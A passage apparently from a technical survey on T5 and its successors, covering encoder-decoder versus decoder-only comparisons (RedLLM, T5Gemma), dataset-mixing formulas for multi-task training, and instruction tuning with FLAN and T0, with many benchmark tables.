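| T5-Large | 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 32.0 |
| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 31.8 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 32.1 |
| Best earlier result | | 89.4 | 84.6 | 90.1 | 33.8 |

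In October 2019, the largest T5 model had the best known results on 18 of 24 tasks, and its SuperGLUE average was just below the human score of 89.8. It set no record in translation. It reached 28.1 BLEU from English to Romanian, against an earlier best of 38.5, and models larger than T5-Large scored little better. Raffel and colleagues suggest that English-only pre-training partly explains these results, and note that most of the best translation systems also trained on machine-translated text.

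To separate the effect of longer training from their other changes, they trained a third model, "baseline-1T", using the original baseline recipe but the full trillion tokens. All three models have 220 million parameters, and the scores are from validation data.

| Model | What changed | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| Baseline-1T | About 30 times more pre-training | 84.80 | 73.90 |
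| T5-Base | The other changes as well | 85.97 | 75.64 |

On SuperGLUE, longer training added 2.5 points and the other changes added 1.7, while T5-11B scored 12.7 points higher than T5-Base. Size also mattered more than training time in a separate test, where Raffel and colleagues gave the baseline four times as much computation. A model four times larger reached 78.04 on SuperGLUE, while training the baseline for four times as many steps gave 74.72.

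### Why T5 needed further training before it could follow a prompt

Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant point out in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) that a T5 model pre-trained only on span corruption has never processed an input without sentinel tokens, and that every target it learned to write begins with one. Fine-tuning easily removes the tendency to output sentinels, but they expected it to be much harder to override with a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

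Their remedy, LM adaptation, was to continue T5's pre-training on ordinary text continuation, with an input such as "Thank you for inviting" and the target "me to your party last week." Each model needs this only once. According to *Controlled Text Generation using T5 based Encoder-Decoder Soft Prompt Tuning* (2022), it took 100,000 additional steps. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) used the same number for its own Base-sized models, after a million steps of span corruption. The result is LM-adapted T5, or T5-LM, which Google later tuned to make Flan-T5.

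Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that span corruption alone is not enough for prompting. On about 30 zero-shot tasks, where guessing would score about 33%, an encoder-decoder trained only on span corruption averaged 34.6%, while one trained on text continuation averaged 39.6%.

T5 was still weak at zero-shot tasks after adaptation. The 11-billion-parameter T5-LM, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 39.0%, while a decoder-only model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained on only 168 billion tokens, averaged 44.2%.

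### Which design works best without task-specific training

Wang and colleagues tested whether T5's advantage in fine-tuning would carry over to tasks a model had not trained on. They combined three architectures with two kinds of pre-training and trained each model on 168 billion tokens of C4. They then tuned every model on the prompted datasets of Sanh and colleagues for another 13 billion tokens. To match computation, they gave the encoder-decoders 11 billion parameters and the other models 4.8 billion.

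The table gives zero-shot accuracy. The last column covers 11 datasets that Sanh and colleagues had kept out of their training data.

| Architecture | Pre-training | About 30 tasks, before tuning | About 30 tasks, after tuning | 11 datasets, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Next token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix model | Text continuation | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Text continuation | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
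| Decoder-only | Span corruption | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix model | Span corruption | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Guessing | | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

The decoder-only model was the best before tuning, but T5's combination of an encoder-decoder and span corruption came first afterward. The encoder-decoder architecture was not an advantage in itself, since the version pre-trained to continue text came last on both sets of tasks. T5's lead over a prefix model with less than half the parameters was 5.4 points on the 11 datasets but only 0.3 on the larger set.

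LM adaptation made little difference when tuning followed. In a test on early versions of the encoder-decoder, adaptation before tuning changed the score on the 11 datasets from 53.7 to 52.6, and the score on the larger set from 45.4 to 45.7. Those models had seen only 42 billion tokens, so this is weak evidence about the fully trained T5, but it suggests that tuning on prompted tasks is enough to stop the model from producing sentinel tokens.

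Wang and colleagues also found that a model's design can be changed partway through training. They took the decoder-only model, gave it the prefix mask, and trained it on span corruption for 51 billion more tokens. After tuning, it scored 54.9 on the 11 datasets, compared with 52.1 for a copy trained on next-token prediction for the same number of extra tokens.

### RedLLM: a comparison at equal size

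Despite these results, decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose tasks, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that the field switched because the GPT models succeeded, not because anyone had shown a weakness in the encoder-decoder design. To test this, they trained an encoder-decoder (RedLLM) and a decoder-only model (DecLLM) at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters.

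This time the two designs had roughly equal parameter counts. The largest DecLLM has 32 layers, and the largest RedLLM has 14 in the encoder and 14 in the decoder. Both use recent components, such as rotary embeddings, which represent the order of tokens. Each model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, code and other text. DecLLM predicted every token in sequences of 2,048. RedLLM read the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence and predicted the other 1,024, so it learned from half as many predictions. Neither model used span corruption.

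The first measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At equal size, DecLLM had lower perplexity but needed about twice the training computation. At equal computation, the trends for the final models nearly overlapped. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the best results at each level of training computation, DecLLM had lower perplexity at almost every level except the lowest ones.

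The gap can be much wider in very small experiments. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) trained models of up to 100 million parameters on up to 1 billion tokens, and its encoder-decoder ended with a loss about 0.7 nats (natural-log units) higher than the decoder-only model's. This means the encoder-decoder assigned the correct token about half the probability that the decoder-only model did, on a geometric average. The paper attributes the gap to the encoder-decoders having too little data to make use of their parameters. Their loss was still falling steeply when training ended.

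Zhang and colleagues then tuned all their models on Flan 2022 and tested them on 13 tasks, including MMLU, BBH and GSM8K. The table gives the average scores. "DecLLM + prefix mask" is DecLLM with bidirectional attention over the input, which they switched on only for tuning.

| Stage and prompt | Model | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, zero-shot | RedLLM | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
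| | DecLLM | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Before tuning, few-shot | RedLLM | 26.5 | 27.8 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| | DecLLM | 26.2 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 43.4 |
| After tuning, zero-shot | RedLLM | 31.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| | DecLLM | 30.0 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| | DecLLM + prefix mask | 33.7 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 63.0 |
| After tuning, few-shot | RedLLM | 31.2 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
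| | DecLLM | 30.1 | 41.6 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| | DecLLM + prefix mask | 31.5 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |

Before tuning, RedLLM did poorly on zero-shot tasks and hardly improved with size. Tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter RedLLM's score by 39.7 points and DecLLM's by 27.1. RedLLM finished slightly ahead, so the pre-trained scores did not predict which model would do better after tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DecLLM led early mostly because its pre-training task resembled the tests, and that a different style of prompt might have helped RedLLM.

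After tuning, RedLLM scored higher than plain DecLLM in seven of the ten comparisons. A gap of a point or two means little, because the leading model changes from one size to the next and each score is the tuned model's best result. The scores are also averages across tasks on which the models differed. RedLLM did much better on ANLI, a hard entailment test, and DecLLM did much better on ARC, a set of science questions.

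The prefix mask made a larger and more consistent difference. With it, DecLLM beat RedLLM in nine of the ten comparisons. This fits the 2019 results, where the mask also accounted for most of the encoder-decoder's lead, and suggests that accuracy does not require a separate encoder.

Two of these findings conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that an encoder-decoder trained on text continuation did badly after tuning, and that switching to the prefix mask only for tuning made no real difference. The most likely reason is the amount of training. RedLLM and DecLLM were pre-trained on nearly ten times as much text and tuned for 190,000 steps instead of 10,000. But the tuning data and several design details also differed, and nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

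RedLLM's clearer advantage is speed. In the largest models, each new output token passes through 14 decoder layers in RedLLM and 32 layers in DecLLM. Zhang and colleagues measured higher throughput for RedLLM in training and inference, and its lead grew with model size. For a given amount of inference computation, RedLLM's scores were nearly the best of any model they tested, even compared with DecLLM with the prefix mask.

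Bidirectional attention requires more computation in long conversations. Adding text to the input changes the vectors for everything before it, so the encoder has to process the whole input again. A model with a causal mask can reuse the vectors it has already computed.

### T5Gemma: turning decoder-only models into encoder-decoders

Google has also released new encoder-decoders under T5's name. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built the first, T5Gemma, from Gemma 2, a family of open decoder-only models. They used one copy of a trained Gemma 2 model as the encoder, removing its causal mask, and another as the decoder, adding an attention step that reads the encoder's output. They initialized this step with a copy of the model's existing attention weights, then trained the combined model on up to 2 trillion more tokens.

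The encoder and decoder can have different sizes. In the name 9B-2B, the first number is the encoder's size. The table gives averages over two different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. The tuned models went through both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

| Model | Parameters | Pre-trained | Tuned |
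|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 billion | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| T5Gemma 2B-2B | 4.0 billion | 49.7 | 46.1 |
| T5Gemma 9B-2B | 10.4 billion | 55.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3 billion | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| T5Gemma 9B-9B | 16.7 billion | 63.1 | 64.5 |

As with RedLLM, the encoder-decoder's advantage grows after tuning, from 1.8 to 7.1 points at the smaller size and from 1.4 to 4.9 at the larger. The 2B-2B and 9B-2B models both take about as long to answer a question as Gemma 2 2B, though they need more memory. The 9B-2B model's large encoder adds little time because it processes the question only once.

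Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens to check whether extra training explained the gain. Its pre-trained score rose only to 48.6, so extra training does not fully explain it. When they left the causal mask in the encoder of the 2B-2B model, the pre-trained score fell by 4.1 points, to below Gemma 2's. The score after instruction tuning fell by 4.7 points but stayed 2.7 above Gemma 2's. Removing the mask therefore explains much of the gain, and the rest could come from the separate encoder or the doubled parameter count. The team did not test a Gemma 2 model with the prefix mask, which was the strongest competitor in the RedLLM study.

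In December 2025, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) introduced the second generation, *T5Gemma 2*. They converted Gemma 3 models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and added image input to all three. They trained the models on UL2, a mixture of five gap-filling tasks. One is T5's original task, which removes 15% of tokens in spans of about 3, and another removes three-quarters of the text in a single piece.

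The gain over the original models shrinks as model size increases. On mathematics, science and code after tuning, T5Gemma 2 leads Gemma 3 by 22.0 points at the smallest size, 16.9 at the middle size and 2.2 at the largest. These leads may understate what T5Gemma 2 can do, because its tuning was lighter than Gemma 3's and included no reinforcement learning. But the trend gives little reason to expect a large advantage in much bigger models, and no RedLLM or T5Gemma model has more than 9 billion parameters per stack. The recent evidence for encoder-decoders also comes largely from one group, since Biao Zhang of Google DeepMind is the first author of all three papers.

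Models also seem to lose some factual knowledge when converted. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answer from memory, the pre-trained Gemma 3 4B scores 65.7 and its T5Gemma 2 counterpart scores 53.1. In the first generation of T5Gemma, the score fell from 60.1 to 51.2 at 2 billion parameters, but only from 76.6 to 75.2 at 9 billion.

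## How many datasets are combined in one training run

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once. Since a text-to-text model has the same output layer and loss for every task, examples of all the tasks can go into the same batch. As Raffel and colleagues put it, multi-task learning then amounts to mixing datasets. If each training example comes from dataset $m$ with probability $r_m$, training minimizes

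$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_m r_m\, \mathcal{L}_m(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the average loss on dataset $m$. The remaining decisions are which datasets to include and how often to sample each one.

A model that sees a small dataset too many times overfits, which means it memorizes the training examples and does worse on new ones. Training on one task can also lower performance on another, which is called negative transfer.

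### Formulas for the sampling rates

The simplest method is to pool all the examples and shuffle them, so that each dataset's rate is proportional to its size. But a few very large datasets can then crowd out the rest. Raffel and colleagues therefore put an artificial limit $K$ on the size of each dataset. If dataset $m$ has $e_m$ examples, its rate is

$$r_m = \frac{\min(e_m, K)}{\sum_n \min(e_n, K)}.$$

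Another method, temperature scaling, raises each rate to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$r_m^{(T)} = \frac{r_m^{1/T}}{\sum_n r_n^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher temperatures bring the rates closer together.

Take three datasets with 400,000, 50,000 and 2,500 examples. The last column shows how many times the model would go through each dataset in a run of 1 million examples.

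| Method | Rates | Passes through each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 |
| Capped at $K$ = 65,536 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.02 | 1.4, 8.5, 8.5 |
| Capped, then $T$ = 2 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.09 | 1.2, 8.4, 38 |
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.8, 6.7, 133 |

The cap reduces training time on the largest dataset and divides the time saved among the others in proportion to their size. Temperature scaling helps the smallest dataset most, but that dataset is then repeated 38 times during training. With equal sampling rates, the smallest dataset is repeated 133 times, and training ends before the model has seen all of the largest.

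### One model for all of T5's tasks

Raffel and colleagues compared these methods with their baseline of pre-training on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning separately on each task. They added T5's gap-filling exercise to the mixture as another task and trained every multi-task model for 786,432 steps, the same total as the baseline. For temperature scaling, they set the cap at about 2.1 million examples, so it affected only the largest datasets.

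| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 39.82 |
| Equal rates | 76.13 | 63.37 | 76.51 | 34.31 |
| $K$ = 65,536 | 80.45 | 69.95 | 77.25 | 34.99 |
| $K$ = 262,144 | 81.67 | 67.94 | 78.17 | 35.19 |
| $K$ = 1,048,576 | 80.80 | 67.38 | 80.36 | 36.93 |
| $K$ = 2,097,152 | 79.83 | 65.10 | 79.50 | 37.22 |
| $T$ = 2 | 81.90 | 69.92 | 79.42 | 36.72 |
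| $T$ = 8 | 77.21 | 66.07 | 77.14 | 35.35 |

Multi-task training did worse than separate fine-tuning on most tasks, and no single cap was best for all of them. SuperGLUE did best with the lowest cap, while French translation, which has a huge dataset, did best with the highest. A temperature of 2 was a good compromise. The comparison gave multi-task training an advantage, because Raffel and colleagues could pick a different checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during the run) for each task.

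Negative transfer is only one possible reason for these results. The baseline spent two-thirds of its steps on unlabelled text, while a multi-task model with a low cap spent far fewer steps on it. Raffel and colleagues suggest that the model trained with equal rates may have scored poorly because it saw too little unlabelled text, overfit the small datasets or trained too little on the large ones.

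### Fine-tuning after multi-task training

Most of the loss disappeared when Raffel and colleagues pre-trained on the mixture and then fine-tuned on each task. They used a cap of 524,288 for all the mixtures in this table.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text, then fine-tuning | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 |
| Mixture only | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 |
| Mixture, then fine-tuning | 83.11 | 71.03 | 80.26 |
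| Mixture without the target task, then fine-tuning on it | 81.98 | 71.68 | 79.97 |
| Mixture without unlabelled text, then fine-tuning | 79.93 | 65.36 | 77.38 |

The fourth row shows "leave-one-out" training, which imitates fine-tuning a finished model on a task it has never seen. It tests whether training on a mixture ties the model to the tasks in it, which would make the model adapt badly to the task left out. The model's SuperGLUE score of 71.68 was about the same as the baseline's, since the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.42). On GLUE it lost 1.3 points, which is more than noise.

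This result suggested that a model could learn something general from a mixture of tasks and use it on a new one. However, the model still trained on labelled examples of the new task before Raffel and colleagues scored it, so the test was not zero-shot. Instruction tuning removes this training on the new task.

The team used mixture pre-training for the released T5 models because it scored about the same as the baseline and let them track performance on the labelled tasks throughout. Larger models overfit small datasets more easily, so the team gave them more unlabelled text. They did this by raising the artificial size assigned to the unlabelled dataset in the capped formula, from 710,000 examples for T5-Small to 133 million for T5-11B.

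### The caps in FLAN and T0

Both 2021 instruction-tuning projects adapted T5's capped formula. Wei, Bosma and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset for FLAN and set $K$ to 3,000, so a dataset with 30,000 examples gets the same rate as one with 3,000. The three datasets in the example above would get rates of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29, which is close to equal mixing.

Equal mixing had done badly for T5, but FLAN's training run was much shorter. It had 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, while T5's multi-task runs used about 50 billion. A shorter run gives the model fewer chances to memorize a small dataset.

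Sanh and colleagues chose a much higher cap for T0, their instruction-tuned version of the 11-billion-parameter T5-LM. They treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. They presumably divided by the number of templates because each template makes another copy of the dataset. With ten templates, for example, each copy counts as 50,000 examples, for a total of 500,000. None of the three example datasets reaches this cap, so their rates would stay at 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01.

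FLAN and T0 differ too much in size, architecture and training data for their scores to show which cap is better.

### ExT5: 107 tasks

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested whether a much larger mixture would help T5. They collected 107 English tasks with 18 million labelled examples and capped each dataset at 300,000.

The ExT5 paper first tested for negative transfer by fine-tuning T5 on pairs of task families, such as summarization and entailment, with three datasets from each family. Each model trained for 200,000 steps, split equally between its two families. Pairing each of the eight families with the other seven gave 56 comparisons. In 21 of them, the paired model did worse on the target family than a model trained on that family alone for 100,000 steps, which gave both models the same amount of that family's data. When the single-family model trained for the full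 200,000 steps, the paired model did worse in 38 comparisons.

The effects of combining tasks were hard to predict. Adding summarization lowered the score for answering questions from memory (14.7 to 7.8), even with equal data, but raised the score for turning questions into database-style queries (72.1 to 78.3). Entailment and commonsense tasks helped most other task families.

Aribandi and colleagues then tried to design a better mixture from these results. They kept the four task families that had helped the others most, mixed them with unlabelled text for pre-training, and fine-tuned the model on SuperGLUE.

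| Labelled tasks in pre-training | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| 48 tasks from the most helpful families | 76.4 |
| 55 tasks chosen at random (average of three draws) | 77.0 |
| All 107 tasks | 79.9 |

Choosing tasks by their measured transfer did no better than choosing them at random, and using all of them worked best. Aribandi and colleagues conclude that negative transfer during fine-tuning does not necessarily harm pre-training. But the full mixture included SuperGLUE's own training data, while the 48-task mixture left out the reading-comprehension family, to which several SuperGLUE tasks belong. About 2.4 points of the 3.8-point gain between the first and last rows come from COPA and CB, two small datasets whose scores vary a lot from run to run.

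The benefit shrank as model size increased, from 2.0 points for the Large model to 0.7 for the next size up and 0.4 for the largest. Performance also improved on tasks outside the mixture, most clearly on ARC's science questions, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.4% for the Base model and from 55.8% to 64.0% for the Large one. Aribandi and colleagues fine-tuned ExT5 on each of these tasks, so this was again not zero-shot transfer.

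In tests with random sets of 30, 55 and 80 tasks, adding tasks helped more reliably when each batch was large. Mixing the labelled tasks into pre-training gave a SuperGLUE score of 79.9, compared with 78.1 for training on them in a separate stage afterwards. Instruction tuning uses a separate stage because it has a different purpose, which is to produce a model that works without further fine-tuning.

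### How developers choose mixtures now

Fine-tuning mixtures today usually consist of a few broad domains, such as mathematics, code, science and conversation. One way to set their proportions is to test the candidate datasets in small runs. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this for a version that reasons before it answers. The team began with a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one other source, trained a model, and repeated this for each source. (For Flan 2022, Google had done the reverse and removed one source at a time.)

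| Training data | Average of nine tests | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| Base mix + precise instructions | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| Base mix + conversations | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
| Base mix + verified reasoning problems | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 |

Adding the precise-instruction data nearly doubled the score on precise instruction following but lowered the coding score by 10 points, a clear case of negative transfer. Each source helped on at least one test, so the final mix of about 2.3 million examples includes some of each. These runs don't fully separate the effect of the type of data from the effect of the amount, because adding a source could double the size of the training set.

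A developer can also search over the proportions directly. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that the best mix for its reasoning model was 60% mathematics, 20% code and 20% science. Mathematics data had at first seemed less useful because it disrupted the format of the model's code. Adding code data mostly fixed this, and the best share of mathematics then rose. A dataset's value can therefore depend on what else is in the mixture, which testing one source at a time may miss.

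Searching becomes expensive as the number of domains grows. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, predict the best proportions from a small number of runs. If $N_i$ of the $N$ training tokens come from domain $i$, they estimate the loss on that domain as

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i (N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i.$$

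The part in brackets is the effective amount of data, which is the domain's own tokens plus a smaller contribution from tokens in other domains. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove. Li and colleagues fit the five constants to results from training on small samples in which they cut one domain to a half or a third of its size, or double or triple it. They then solve for the proportions that minimize the total loss at the full training size. Each extra token from a domain helps less than the one before, so the solution uses more than one domain.

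In tests with three domains, this came close to an exhaustive search of 21 mixtures, with perplexity averaging only 0.66% higher than with the best one. Li and colleagues also changed the proportions of Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning collection that is about half mathematics. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Original proportions | Equal tokens per domain | Equal examples per domain | Predicted proportions |
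|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The predicted proportions beat the original ones each time, but for the two larger models a version of equal mixing did about as well. The predicted proportions also lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 65.3 to 51.2, even though they included a larger share of precise-instruction data. Li and colleagues had to repeat this data because there was too little of it, and they suspect that the model overfitted. The formula does not account for this because it counts a repeated token the same as a new one. On Orca, a collection that includes the FLAN and T0 data, all the proportions gave similar benchmark averages, and a lower validation loss did not mean a higher score.

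Newer methods try to find good proportions with less computation. *FastMix* (2026) uses gradient descent to find proportions for eight fine-tuning domains, whereas some earlier methods had to train hundreds of small models. It is hard to say which method is best. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that papers test their methods on different models and amounts of data, so their results are not directly comparable.

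Some developers now train separate models first and combine them afterwards. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student model. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token, with the loss

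$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution $\pi_\theta$ is from that of teacher $i$. This step replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, which DeepSeek says often lowers performance. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), several other leading developers use the same approach.

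Using separate specialists still requires choosing proportions, since each teacher has a weight $w_i$. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) notes that the student usually also needs fine-tuning on mixed data before it can learn from the teachers. The paper proposes skipping this stage by starting the student from a weighted combination of the specialists' parameters. In its tests, a student built this way could start out worse than one fine-tuned on mixed data but end up better.

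## Training on instructions so that a model can attempt unseen tasks

T5 and ExT5 had to be trained on labelled examples of a new task before they could do it. Instruction tuning aims to remove that step, and it starts by replacing task prefixes with written instructions. T5's prefix "mnli" means nothing outside the training data, so a user cannot make up a similar prefix for a new task and expect T5 to respond to it. A written instruction uses ordinary words, which the model knows from pre-training and from the instructions for other tasks. If a model has learned to answer "Do these two sentences mean the same thing?", it may be able to attempt "Does this sentence follow from that one?" without training on the second question.

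### From a prefix to a template

A template has an input pattern and a target pattern, with slots for the fields of a data record. An inference record contains a premise, a hypothesis and a label. One template that Sanh and colleagues used puts the premise and hypothesis into the question "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and turns the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction into "yes", "maybe" and "no".

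The table puts one MNLI example into four forms. The last two are illustrations in the style of the instruction-tuning datasets.

| Form | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| T5 prefix | mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. | entailment |
| T0 template | If "I hate pigeons" is true, is it also true that "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity"? | yes |
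| Another wording | I hate pigeons. Can we conclude that my feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity? Answer yes, no or maybe. | yes |
| Turned around | Write a sentence that must be true if this one is true: I hate pigeons. | My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. |

Some templates reverse the original task, so that a classification example becomes a writing task. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, included such templates for variety. For a dataset of film reviews, for example, some FLAN templates have the model write a review. Some T0 templates have the model write a document that fits a given summary.

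### FLAN

Wei, Bosma and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter decoder-only model trained only on next-token prediction. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment or entailment, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. They formatted each training example with a randomly chosen template for its dataset. The instructions were typically a single sentence. Tuning took about 60 hours on 128 TPU cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as pre-training.

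Wei et al. (2021) grouped Flan's datasets into clusters by task type and counted a task as unseen only if the model had not been tuned on any dataset in its cluster. This meant tuning a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test. If they had left out only the dataset used for scoring, a model tuned on MNLI would have counted as zero-shot on RTE, although both are entailment datasets. For the entailment tests they also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is similar to judging entailment. They acknowledge that assigning datasets to clusters is partly subjective.

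The main comparison was with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter decoder-only model that OpenAI released in 2020 without instruction tuning. FLAN's zero-shot scores beat GPT-3's on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them they also beat GPT-3's few-shot scores. These counts use the template that did best on a development set, and choosing it requires labelled examples. The table instead gives FLAN's average over all templates and the standard deviation across them. Scores are accuracy, except for translation, which is in BLEU.

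| Dataset | Task | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 2 | Entailment | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 ± 1.3 |
| RTE | Entailment | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 ± 7.9 |
| CB | Entailment | 42.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 ± 14.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 ± 1.3 |
| WMT'14 | English to French | 11.2 | 25.2 | 32.9 ± 1.1 |
| StoryCloze | Choosing a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 ± 1.3 |
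| Winogrande | Resolving an ambiguous reference | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 ± 2.5 |

The comparison with LaMDA-PT isolates the effect of tuning best, because FLAN is the same model after tuning. It probably overstates FLAN's gain somewhat, since LaMDA-PT was tested with unadapted prompts that OpenAI had designed for GPT-3. FLAN still scored well below models that had trained on the task. T5 with 11 billion parameters, a twelfth as many as FLAN, scores 92.5% on RTE after fine-tuning, about 14 points above FLAN's average.

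Instruction tuning did little for tasks that ask the model to complete a text. On seven commonsense and coreference datasets, most of which ask the model to choose the best continuation, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible next sentence, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei, Bosma and colleagues explain that these tasks are nearly identical to next-token prediction, so the model doesn't need an instruction. Their explanation fits most of the results but not StoryCloze, which is also a continuation task and improved by almost 13 points.

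When Wei, Bosma and colleagues added up to 16 solved examples to the prompt, FLAN's average score rose in every task cluster they tested. Examples helped most where the form of the answer was complicated, as in translation or turning a table into sentences. They also made scores depend less on the prompt's wording. On CB, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 82.6%, and the standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 to 4.4 points. Scores fell on a few datasets, such as the third round of ANLI, where accuracy dropped from 47.0% to 42.8%.

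### T0 and the Public Pool of Prompts

Sanh and colleagues tested the same idea on a model less than a tenth the size of FLAN, tuning the 11-billion-parameter T5-LM to produce T0. They built a tool for writing templates and put out an open call to the research community, which 36 people from 24 institutions answered. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when they published the paper.

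Contributors had to write templates that were grammatical and made sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. Sanh and colleagues removed templates that required counting or numbered positions, so a model that finds an answer in a passage copies the words instead of giving their location. They otherwise encouraged contributors to vary their templates. In one template for detecting duplicate questions, the writer claims to be a Quora administrator and asks whether it is all right to merge two posts.

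Sanh and colleagues held out four types of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion and word senses (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They chose entailment partly because most people can do it without being trained to. They tested a single T0 model on all four, whereas FLAN required a new model for each held-out cluster. For each dataset, they reported the median score over all templates rather than picking the best wording, since that would have used labelled examples of the unseen task.

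T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. It also improved on the untuned T5-LM on all 11, so the gain did not come from T5's pre-training alone. On 13 of 14 BIG-bench tasks, at least one version of T0 beat Google's untuned decoder-only models. The comparison with GPT-3 puts T0 at a disadvantage, because OpenAI published only one prompt per dataset, which Sanh and colleagues believe was the best one found by manual tuning.

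HellaSwag and Winogrande were the two exceptions, as they had been for FLAN. Sanh and colleagues followed up on the FLAN paper's explanation by removing the instruction, so that T0 saw only the unfinished text. On HellaSwag, its median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's score. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so most of T0's advantage over guessing appeared only without the instruction. On Winogrande, removing the instruction made no real difference.

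Compared with FLAN, T0 did better on CB and RTE, about the same on StoryCloze and COPA, and worse on Winogrande and ANLI. Its lead on CB and RTE may be partly due to the hold-out rules, since T0 was trained on paraphrase datasets and FLAN's entailment model was not. T0++, a version trained on more data, matched or beat FLAN on five of these datasets. But the extra data included COPA and coreference tasks, so only its entailment results are zero-shot.

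### Which part of the training produces the gain

To test whether multi-task training alone could have produced these gains, Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned the same model on the same datasets without instructions, in two ways. One version received only the raw input, such as "The dog runs.", with a French sentence as the target. The other received the task and dataset name before the input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

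| Training input | Test input | Entailment | Reading | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
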